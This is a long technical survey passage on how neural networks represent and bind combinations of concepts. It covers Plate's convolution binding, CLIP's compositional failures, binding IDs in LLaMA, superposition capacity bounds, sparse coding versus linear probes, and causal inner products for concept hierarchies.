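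The same method can bind words to grammatical roles. Binding "dog" to the role of chaser and "cat" to the role of chased gives a different table from the reverse, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" no longer have the same representation.

The drawback is the size of the table. Two vectors with n and m dimensions need nm cells, and adding a third vector with l dimensions raises this to nml. If each vector has 1,000 dimensions, a pair needs a million cells and a triple needs a billion. Nested structures, such as a sentence inside a sentence, multiply the size again at every level.

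### Compressed binding

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the size fixed by using circular convolution. For two vectors c and x with n coordinates, numbered from 0, the result has coordinates

t_j = Σ_k c_k x_(j−k)

where the subscripts wrap around, so that −1 means n − 1. This adds up the cells of the tensor product along diagonals, which reduces n² cells to n numbers. With two dimensions, the result is (c₀x₀ + c₁x₁, c₀x₁ + c₁x₀). Convolving red with cube gives (0, 1), and so does convolving blue with sphere, so the first scene is (0, 2). The second is (0, −2), which means that the pairing has survived the compression.

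In larger examples, compression adds noise, so convolving the stored vector with an approximate inverse of "cube" returns a distorted version of the colour. The system needs a separate memory of all the possible answers, from which it picks the closest. This works if the vectors' coordinates are random and independent. The number of pairs that fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Plate estimated that a vector of 512 numbers could comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items, whereas the full tensor product of two such vectors has 262,144 numbers.

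Plate simulated this with 512 dimensions. He represented "Mark ate the fish" as a vector for eating, plus the eater's role convolved with Mark, plus the role of the thing eaten convolved with the fish. When he extracted the eater, the result had a similarity of 0.62 to Mark and 0.47 to John, the next closest. He then put this sentence inside another, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", and extracted the eater in a single step. Mark was still the closest match, but with a similarity of only 0.27, compared with 0.23 for the next closest. Convolution also ignores order, so it can confuse the agent of an object with the object of an agent when the same roles recur inside each other. Plate mentions variants that avoid this.

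Convolution is one of many binding operations. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) cites work on tensor products, a comparison of "vector symbolic architectures" (the family that includes Plate's method) and earlier work that fitted linear models to combine word meanings. Some of these operations are easy for a network to perform. For example, Plate notes that convolving with a fixed vector amounts to multiplying by a matrix, which a single layer can do. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks bind in any of these ways.

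### Does CLIP lose the pairing?

CLIP, an image-text model, compresses a whole picture into one vector and compares it with a caption's vector by cosine similarity. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) distinguish two abilities such a model might have. Concept recognition means that the colours and shapes in the picture score higher than absent ones. Object recognition means that the combinations in the picture score higher than absent combinations, so for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, "red cube" scores higher than "blue cube". They say that a model binds concepts if it can do both.

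Lewis and colleagues in 2022, and several other studies over the following two years, found that CLIP recognises single concepts reliably but often fails to tell which ones belong together. The embeddings may not contain the pairing, or they may contain it in a form that cosine similarity between a picture and a caption cannot capture.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) supports the second explanation. When CLIP matches pictures with captions, it acts like a bag-of-words model, treating its input as an unordered collection of concepts. But probes trained on picture embeddings alone, or on caption embeddings alone, can often recover which property belongs to which object.

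Uselis and colleagues looked for where embeddings of two-object scenes record which colour belongs to which shape. They estimated a vector for each object in each position by averaging the embeddings of all scenes with that object there. Sums of these vectors explained 92 per cent of the variance of CLIP's caption embeddings and 84 per cent for computer-rendered images, compared with 69 and 53 per cent in untrained networks. In trained CLIP, sums of separate concept vectors for colours and shapes, which cannot record the pairing, explained 84 per cent for captions and 71 per cent for images. The pairing must therefore be in the part of the embedding that these concept vectors do not explain.

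To test this, Uselis and colleagues subtracted either the concept vectors or the object vectors from each embedding and trained new linear probes on what was left. The table gives the probes' accuracy, with concepts first and objects second.

| Subtracted | Captions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Concept vectors | 0.06 / 0.99 | 0.05 / 0.85 |
| Object vectors | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 |

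Because the probes are linear, they can still detect a red cube when they can no longer detect red. Once the shared "red" component is gone, the red objects may have no direction in common, although each combination still has its own.

Object vectors can also be used to edit a scene's embedding. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from the embedding of a CLEVR scene and added the vector of the same object with one concept changed. The edited embedding retrieved the intended scene with an accuracy of 1.00, or 0.97 when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects. CLIP's embeddings thus add at the level of whole objects, which preserves the pairing of properties with objects because an object's vector is more than the sum of its colour and shape.

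### Why matching pictures with captions still fails

For cosine similarity to work, the picture encoder and the caption encoder must produce compatible vectors for the same combination, including combinations absent from training. Uselis and colleagues suggest this is likely only if both encoders construct their vectors for objects by a simple rule. They tested whether such a rule exists by training small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 to 4,096 units. They were trained on 10 to 90 per cent of the possible objects and tested on scenes containing only the other objects.

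When the networks had trained on more than 30 per cent of the objects, probes could recognise the concepts in the predicted embeddings with over 80 per cent accuracy. For CLIP's image embeddings, object recognition never exceeded 20 per cent. Other prediction methods, such as random forests, gave a similar pattern. CLIP therefore seems to represent each combination in its own way, which makes it hard for two encoders to produce matching embeddings for new combinations. Uselis and colleagues say only that this may explain the failure to match pictures with captions, and the evidence is indirect. What they count as a simple rule also depends on the methods they used to look for one.

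To test whether training could produce such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch, each with about 20 million parameters. One encoded scenes of up to two objects, and the other encoded descriptions of single concepts or objects. Both read tokens rather than real pictures. The test scenes again contained only objects absent from training, and the researchers created the wrong answers by swapping properties between the two objects in a scene.

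With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they recognised new ones accurately. With 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect when the share they saw rose from 30 to 40 per cent. Small networks could predict the successful models' embeddings, even for new objects.

Uselis and colleagues then fitted formulas to these embeddings. The additive formula sums one vector for each colour and shape in the scene. A second formula adds the coordinate-by-coordinate product of each object's colour vector and shape vector. This closely resembles Plate's method, because circular convolution becomes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication after a change of axes. A third formula multiplies the vectors of all the concepts in the scene together. The additive formula recovered concepts but not objects, and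 the third formula recovered objects best. Across about 500 trained models, those that generalised better also fitted the third formula better. On CLIP's embeddings, the same formula recovered concepts but almost no objects.

The additive and product formulas also differ in how they treat position. The additive formula uses the same vector for "red" in either position, so it cannot distinguish the two scenes. The product formulas use different vectors for the first and second objects. A sum with position-specific vectors could also distinguish the scenes, so some of the product formulas' advantage might come from encoding position rather than from multiplying.

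*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) looks for a more basic limit. It treats CLIP's embeddings as unit vectors in N dimensions and points out that the world contains far more than N objects, attributes and compositions. Uselis and colleagues cite it as suggesting that recognising concepts and recognising objects fundamentally conflict. Their own models did both using cosine similarity in 512 dimensions, although the object test used only swapped combinations as wrong answers.

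A small example also shows that cosine similarity does not rule out binding. If we add c × s as a third coordinate to each object in the original arrangement, the red cube is (1, 1, 1), the blue sphere (−1, −1, 1), the blue cube (−1, 1, −1) and the red sphere (1, −1, −1). A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere is then their sum, (0, 0, 2). Its cosine similarity is about 0.58 to both objects present and −0.58 to the two absent ones. A proof that CLIP-like models cannot bind must therefore rely on further assumptions about how the embeddings combine.

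### Binding vectors in language models

A transformer that reads text has an easier task, because it keeps a separate vector for each token and can attend back to all of them. It can therefore bind properties to things by addition. In "The circle is green. The square is blue", it could add one tag to the vectors for "circle" and "green", and another to those for "square" and "blue". It could then find the circle's colour by looking for the colour with the same tag. This works only while the vectors stay at their own tokens, because summing them into a single vector would lose the pairing again.

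Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for such tags, which they call binding IDs. Most of their experiments used LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023. A typical text placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model then had to name the city where one of them lives. According to their hypothesis, the activations for the k-th person e and the k-th country a are

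f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where the f terms identify the person or country and the b terms are the tags.

Tags can't be observed directly, but Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two of them by averaging, over 500 samples, the difference between the activations for the second country and those for the first. The identities of the countries average out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0), with numbering from 0. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags, so that the model answers that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The same method can swap the people's tags. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

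| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | People's tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy fell almost to 0, which means the model gave the other person's city. If the edit had merely damaged the activations, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These results are strong causal evidence for the tags in these texts.

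The tags are not simply token positions, because the answers hardly changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information to make the two people appear to trade places. Weighted sums of tags also worked as tags, but the model's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the two tags in use were too close together.

Tags also carried over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from texts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then inserted tags estimated from other texts. Tags from sentences about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 0.71 and tags from sentences about favourite foods raised it to 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the task's own tags. Tags from short biographies raised it only to 0.47. The biographies describe each person over many tokens, and the method edits only a few.

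The interventions also worked less reliably in smaller models, and their effects were weaker when the question needed another step of reasoning, such as finding a person's favourite colour from the city where they live. On that task, LLaMA 65B answered 73 to 79 per cent of questions correctly, and swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy to between 24 and 28 per cent.

Tulu 13B, a model trained to follow instructions, used a mechanism other than binding IDs in a multiple-choice task. The prompt assigned letters to "Positive" and "Negative" before showing a film review. When the activations of two tokens at the end of an option were replaced with those from a prompt with the letters swapped, the model's answers almost completely reversed. With binding IDs, this should have made no difference, because the option and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. The model must have stored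 the letter itself with the option.

### Retrieval from longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt's texts contained only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks and two of them on ten tasks. Earlier work had suggested that a model answers "What does Ann love?" by finding Ann's place in the list, such as second, and then retrieving the item in that place. That explanation is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's result about token positions, since a tag could mean "second pair" and keep that meaning when the tokens move.

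Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism and propose two others. A lexical mechanism retrieves the item bound to the word "Ann". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer that the model found at an earlier step. To separate the three, they built pairs of prompts. In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before retrieval. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector carries "second place", "ale" if it carries "Ann", and "pie" if it carries a pointer to "pie".

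With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring groups, as if position were encoded only approximately. The other two mechanisms compensated. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and on the reflexive one when it came first, as in "Who loves tea?" Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Tim" cannot contain the "tea" that follows it.

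A simpler possible explanation for the reflexive result is that the copied vector already contained the answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first. Copying the vector at the same layer as before no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the vector must therefore have held a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself, and the first prompt had no "cod" for it to point to.

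They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i,

score(i) = w_pos N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) [i = l] + w_ref(r) [i = r]

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve N centred on p, whose width σ depends on p. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B on one task and compared the resulting probabilities with the model's on combinations of p, l and r that they had held out, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical distributions. The formula scored 0.95. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. These scores describe averages over 150 interventions for each combination, so they don't mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of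 individual answers.

As Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted more filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

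## Must concepts be linear and orthogonal to combine?

Stein and colleagues required concepts from different attributes to be nearly orthogonal, although vectors can add up without this. A skewed version of the colour-and-shape example shows what can go wrong when they overlap. Red stays at (1, 0) and blue at (−1, 0), but the shapes now overlap with the colours:

cube = (0.8, 0.6), sphere = (−0.8, −0.6)

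Each object is still the sum of its colour and its shape, so the red cube is at (1.8, 0.6), the blue cube at (−0.2, 0.6), the red sphere at (0.2, −0.6) and the blue sphere at (−1.8, −0.6).

### What overlap costs

The dot product with red is 1.8 for the red cube and −0.2 for the blue cube, because "cube" contributes 0.8 to both. Red objects still score above zero and blue ones below, but the blue cube and the red sphere are now close to the boundary, and a third attribute could push either one across. If "large" also has a dot product of 0.8 with red, a large blue cube scores −1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.6 and is classified as red. The angles between concepts should therefore help predict errors on their combinations.

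Editing the colour by replacing its coordinate also fails. Giving the red cube the colour coordinate of blue puts it at (−1, 0.6), but the blue cube is at (−0.2, 0.6), because the replacement removes the 0.8 contributed by "cube" along with the red. Adding blue minus red, (−2, 0), gives the right answer because it keeps the contribution of "cube".

As in the earlier slanted example, a vector orthogonal to cube and sphere, here (1, −4/3), corrects the reading to 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. But this vector has length 5/3, so if the activations contain equal random noise in every direction, the corrected reading has 5/3 times as much noise as the uncorrected one. For two concept vectors at an angle θ, the factor is 1/sin θ, or about 5.8 at 10 degrees. Overlapping concepts can therefore combine, but reading them becomes less reliable as the overlap grows.

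### An argument that both properties are necessary

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that under standard training, a model must have linear, orthogonal representations to handle new combinations. They consider a fixed encoder, which turns each input into a vector, and q attributes with n values each, giving n^q combinations. A linear reader learns to identify each attribute's value from a training set that contains only some of the combinations. They state three requirements.

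Divisibility means that for every combination, the space has a region where the reader outputs that combination. Transferability means that a reader trained on any permitted training set correctly identifies the attributes of all combinations. Stability means that readers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities for every input, so retraining on another permitted set doesn't change, for example, the probability that an input is a cat rather than a dog.

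The theorem covers attributes with two values and readers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classifiers. It applies to either of two families of training sets: all sets of 2^(q−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them, or all sets made up of one combination and the q others that differ from it in a single attribute. For either family, the requirements hold if and only if each vector is a sum of one vector per attribute and the difference between the vectors for one attribute's two values is orthogonal to the corresponding difference for any other attribute.

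The proof uses the known result that, when a linear boundary can separate the classes, this kind of training by gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them. With only colour and shape, both families consist of all sets of three objects, so the skewed example is easy to check. Suppose we train the colour reader on the red cube, the blue cube and the blue sphere. The widest margin lies between the two cubes, so the boundary is halfway between them, where the first coordinate is 0.8. The red sphere has a first coordinate of 0.2, so the reader misclassifies it as blue. If we leave out the blue cube instead, the reader misclassifies it as red. In the original orthogonal example, the boundary is the vertical axis whichever object we leave out, so the reader always classifies the fourth object correctly.

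A reader trained on all four skewed objects would find the direction (1, −4/3) and make no mistakes, so the vectors themselves can be read correctly. Orthogonality becomes necessary because training maximises the margin and the theorem requires the reader to succeed whichever permitted training set it is trained on. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also point out that the theorem assumes the reader is retrained while the encoder stays fixed, whereas in practice developers train an encoder once, on a single dataset.

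### How many dimensions do the attributes need?

Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear readers can identify q attributes in all their combinations only if the space has at least q dimensions. This bound doesn't depend on how many values each attribute has. Three colours, for example, can lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. If a linear reader scores them with −x − 1/2, 0 and x − 1/2, the correct colour gets the highest score at each point. Two attributes with three values each can therefore fit in a plane.

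The minimum number of dimensions depends on how strict the reading has to be. If a reader must give one fixed score to every present value and another to every absent value, the space needs at least 1 + q(n − 1) dimensions, which is five for this example. In synthetic experiments, training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss came closest to the minimum of q, while training with a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question typically needed about 2q dimensions.

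### Measurements on vision models

To find out how close real models come, Uselis and colleagues tested encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from pictures with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from pictures alone. They used three image datasets that systematically combine attributes such as shape, size, colour and position. Like Trager and colleagues, they rebuilt each embedding by adding together average embeddings, one for each of the image's attribute values.

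The sums explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The researchers measured this only in the part of the embedding that linear probes use, and rescaled that part so that a few strong directions could not dominate the score. Current encoders are therefore partly additive, but much of the variation between combinations does not come from separate attributes.

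Directions for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for directions for the same attribute. In an untrained encoder, the similarity between attributes was 0.32, so training appears to separate the attributes.

The researchers also trained linear probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. On all three datasets, the probes were more accurate for encoders with more additive embeddings. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across models. Better training could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

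None of these encoders is a language model that predicts text. The theory could apply to a language model's last step, which is linear and is trained with cross-entropy. But that step predicts tokens and has no separate readout for each attribute. The theory also assumes that later computation is linear or treats it as part of the encoder, so it explains little about the middle layers of a transformer. It also doesn't cover binding, because it describes each input by a single list of attribute values.

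### Storing more concepts than dimensions

The minimum of q dimensions applies only when all combinations must be readable, including the one in which every concept is present. It therefore doesn't rule out superposition, which relies on only a few concepts being active in any one input (sparsity).

Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can each stand for a concept that is either present or absent. The dot product between any two is −1/2. The vectors of the present concepts are added, and each concept's reading is the dot product of its vector with the sum. If one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −1/2. If two are present, their readings are 1/2 each and the third is −1. A threshold of 1/4 gets all these cases right. The method fails only when all three are present, because the vectors then sum to zero, the same result as when no concept is present.

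Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies this situation in general. Suppose a text has a list z of m concept strengths, of which at most k differ from zero, and the model's activation is

y = Az

where the columns of A are the concept vectors. If A has more columns than rows, infinitely many lists z produce the same y. But with suitable concept vectors in about k log(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, we can recover the right list by choosing the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The concept vectors need not be orthogonal. This method is nonlinear, because it weighs all the concepts against each other instead of reading each one with a fixed vector.

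### Why linear readers need more room

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* works out what happens if the reader has to be linear. If bᵢ is the vector that reads concept i, and aⱼ is the concept vector of concept j, the reading is

ẑᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

Every other active concept interferes with concept i. If each of k concepts can contribute an error of up to μ, the total error can reach kμ, so μ must be below ε/k to keep the error below a tolerance ε for every combination. The largest overlap among m random directions in d dimensions is roughly √(log m / d), so d has to grow like k² log m / ε².

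The paper also proves that a better choice of vectors cannot greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. If the space is too small, any large enough group of concepts contains a pair that interfere, so at least one reader receives interference from 2k other concepts. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, and if those k are all active at once, the error exceeds the tolerance. The minimum is therefore (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, up to constant factors. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the reader doesn't change how this minimum grows.

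Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into both formulas. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, they are

nonlinear: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920

linear: (100² / ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000

A typical transformer's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the first but not for the second.

These figures set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they illustrate how the two methods scale and do not predict the capacity of any real model. The lower bound for linear readers also requires ε to exceed k^(3/2) √5 / √m, which is about 2.2 here. That is more than the largest possible strength of a concept, so the bound does not apply to this case, though a version for concepts that are either present or absent does. The explicit construction with random vectors would need about 2.2 million dimensions for ε = 0.5, more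 than the one million needed to give each concept its own axis.

### Separate vectors for reading and writing

The formula for the reading contains no product of two concept vectors. A reader bᵢ has to be nearly orthogonal to the concept vectors of the other concepts, but those concept vectors can point in almost any direction relative to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* illustrates this with an extreme construction. Start with nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ and two further directions u and v, also nearly orthogonal to everything else, and set

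aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u, bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v

Any two concept vectors now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each concept vector has a similarity of only about 0.1 to its own reader. The readings still work because u and v are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of aᵢ and bⱼ is approximately that of cᵢ and cⱼ.

These vectors are again longer, more than three times the length of the cᵢ, and the small overlaps that remain have a larger effect, so the construction needs more dimensions. The paper shows that if all concept vectors and readers have length close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each reader must point along its own concept vector and different concepts must be nearly orthogonal. Linear reading alone therefore allows large overlaps, as in the skewed example, but a limit on length rules them out.

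### Typical and worst-case combinations

The k² in these bounds comes from requiring one set of vectors to work for every combination of k concepts, including the one whose interference happens to add up in the worst way. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes one combination and draws the concept vectors at random. Some interference is then positive and some negative, and much of it cancels. Without other noise, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

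d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The estimated number of dimensions grows in proportion to k, not k². For a million concepts with 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. The worst-case construction needs 2.2 million for the same tolerance. With 4,096 dimensions and the other values unchanged, the formula allows 26 active concepts. The estimate is cautious, so a linear reader might need fewer dimensions.

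This calculation applies equally to familiar and new combinations because it assumes random vectors, which a trained model doesn't have. Vompa notes that concepts which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. "Christmas in July" would not get this benefit. A guarantee for random vectors may therefore be too optimistic for unfamiliar combinations, which are the ones that test compositional generalisation. Vompa also calls the connection to real language models speculative.

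### Holding out combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested new combinations directly, using artificial data for which they knew the true concepts and their vectors. Their simplest design has three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data pair the first concept with the second, and the second with the third. The test data pair the first with the third. The task is to decide whether the strength of the first concept exceeds 0.5.

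A linear probe can fail this test even after perfect training. Suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and the probe is trained to detect whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. When the first two concepts are active, the activation is (z₁, z₂), so the only straight boundary that is always correct is the vertical line at 0.5. This boundary also works when the second and third are active, because the first coordinate is then −z₃, which is never above 0.5. But when the held-out combination of the first and third is active, the activation is (z₁ − z₃, −z₃). With z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.7, the first coordinate is 0.2, and the probe wrongly outputs no. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which z₁ exceeds 0.5.

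A nonlinear method can still recover the concept values. Each pair of active concepts fills its own sector of the plane, so the method can first identify which pair is active. If the first and third concepts are active, subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives z₁ exactly.

Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, but their encoders estimate all the concept strengths in a single pass, using weights fitted to the training data. If one concept always appears with another during training, the encoder can learn to rely on the second to estimate the first. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these autoencoders with FISTA, an algorithm that solves for the strengths anew on each input, adjusting them step by step to rebuild the activation while keeping the sum of their absolute values small.

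An oracle baseline gave FISTA the true concept vectors. FISTA's codes then yielded about 97 per cent accuracy on held-out combinations, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. The data therefore contained enough information to solve the task.

FISTA did less well in a variant called DL-FISTA, which has to learn the vectors from the data. With up to 500 concepts, DL-FISTA reached 92 per cent accuracy on held-out combinations, compared with 83 per cent for linear probes on the raw activations. With more concepts, it did worse than the probes. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probes at any size.

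To find the cause, the researchers kept each autoencoder's learned directions but replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly improved the recovery of the concepts, because many of the learned directions were wrong and no way of computing the strengths could make up for that. More training data helped DL-FISTA but not the autoencoders. In a test with 100 concepts, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the correlation between the strengths DL-FISTA recovered and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples.

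### Sparse coding on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers to sort texts from eight datasets, for instance by topic, sentiment or programming language. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | DL-FISTA | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
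| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations is only 0.17 points on each model. The autoencoder's codes scored slightly higher than the raw activations on one dataset of news articles (94.62 against 94.55), although the researchers conclude that the codes never do better. That difference is well within the error.

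These results don't test new combinations, because the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. The results show that DL-FISTA can run on a real model with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but the evidence that it fails on held-out combinations still comes only from artificial data.

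A compromise is to let an autoencoder refine its first estimate in several steps. When Vompa tried this on activations from CLIP, 16 steps raised the variance explained from 70.0 to 75.8 per cent. On the language model Qwen3 4B, the variance explained hardly changed. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.132 with 16 steps and by 0.100 without refinement, so nonlinear reading is not always better, even on familiar data. The autoencoder from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which picks one direction at a time, raised the loss by only 0.041. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong directions in the language model, which this autoencoder can subtract first.

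### Orthogonal under which inner product?

All these angles depend on the ordinary dot product, which is an arbitrary choice for the vectors γ(y) that a language model uses to score its output tokens. The model's predictions depend only on the products λ(x) · γ(y). If we multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix M and every λ(x) by the inverse of M's transpose, the predictions stay the same, but the angles between the token vectors can change. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) leaves red at (1, 0) and moves the skewed cube to (0, 1), which turns the skewed example back into the original one.

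Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2024 to let meaning settle the choice. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, as the language of a word can vary independently of whether it refers to a man or a woman. A causal inner product is one that makes all such pairs orthogonal. To compute one, they transform the token vectors by

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

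where E[γ] is the average token vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the coordinates vary together. This operation, called whitening, centres the vectors and then rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening the four skewed objects makes colour and shape exactly orthogonal, because each colour occurs equally often with each shape. A real vocabulary is not balanced in this way, so there whitening can only approximate the result.

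A causal inner product also lets us use the same vector to make an object red and to read its colour.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended this approach to hierarchies. They derived that the vector for a broad concept should be orthogonal to the difference between a narrower concept and the broad one:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

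If the vector for animal is (1, 0), then mammal could be (1, 1) and bird (1, −1). Moving from bird to mammal changes only the second coordinate, so the result is still an animal. This is a form of additive composition, since the mammal vector is the sum of the animal vector and a vector for whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals. Park and colleagues tested more than 900 concepts from WordNet and reported that their representations in Gemma and Llama 3 models fit this pattern.

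### Would any set of concepts look orthogonal?

Golechha and colleagues object that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. They reran the experiments with the original code and found the same pattern for categories filled with unrelated objects, and even for untrained token vectors. Joy and sadness also came out orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This last result is a weaker objection than it seems, because joy and sadness are not strict opposites, since most words express neither.

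Golechha and colleagues start their explanation with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Suppose the tokens a, b and c form an invented category, "blegg", and a alone forms a subcategory, "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members, blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and lant is (1, 0, 0). Both blegg · lant and blegg · blegg are 1/3, so blegg · (lant − blegg) is zero and the invented hierarchy satisfies the equation exactly. (They add the members instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but their argument works with averages.) Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in n dimensions have cosine similarities of only about 1/√n, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model that Park and colleagues used.

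Near-orthogonality alone is not enough to pass the test, however. If animal and mammal were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between animal and mammal − animal would be about −0.71, not 0. The invented categories pass because the broader category includes every word in the narrower one, so their averages overlap just enough to make the cosine similarity 0. The equation therefore holds whenever one list of words with orthogonal vectors contains the other, even if the words have nothing in common.

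Park and colleagues have no published exchange with Golechha and colleagues, but their slides include a relevant control that compares Gemma's vectors across the whole WordNet hierarchy with shuffled ones. If shuffling gives each concept the wrong parent, it removes both the overlap between the word lists and the hierarchy of meanings, so the control can't show which of the two produced the result. A stricter test would estimate the vector for "animal" from some animal words and check whether other animal words also score highly on it. Random token vectors would fail this test because their average resembles only the vectors used to compute it.

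The objection also affects how to interpret small causal inner products between concepts. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which studies effects between languages, treats near-zero values as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. If whitening produces near-zero values for most pairs, the exceptions are more informative than the near-zero values.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies. They found that the tendency of two words to occur near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. From this they proved what the main directions of variation should be in word2vec, a simple method that computes word vectors from co-occurrence statistics. For a small hierarchy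 of organisms, one direction should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The predictions matched both word2vec and Gemma 2B.

Nearly orthogonal random vectors would not satisfy this prediction, because it concerns the order in which the branches separate. But word2vec produces the same pattern without any layers that could reason about categories, so finding it in Gemma is not evidence that the model combines "animal" with a distinguishing feature to get "mammal". Nava and Wyart also examined only vectors for single words, which a model can learn one at a time. A phrase such as "red cube" has no stored vector, so the model must compute its representation from the context.

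## Can geometry predict which combinations will fail?

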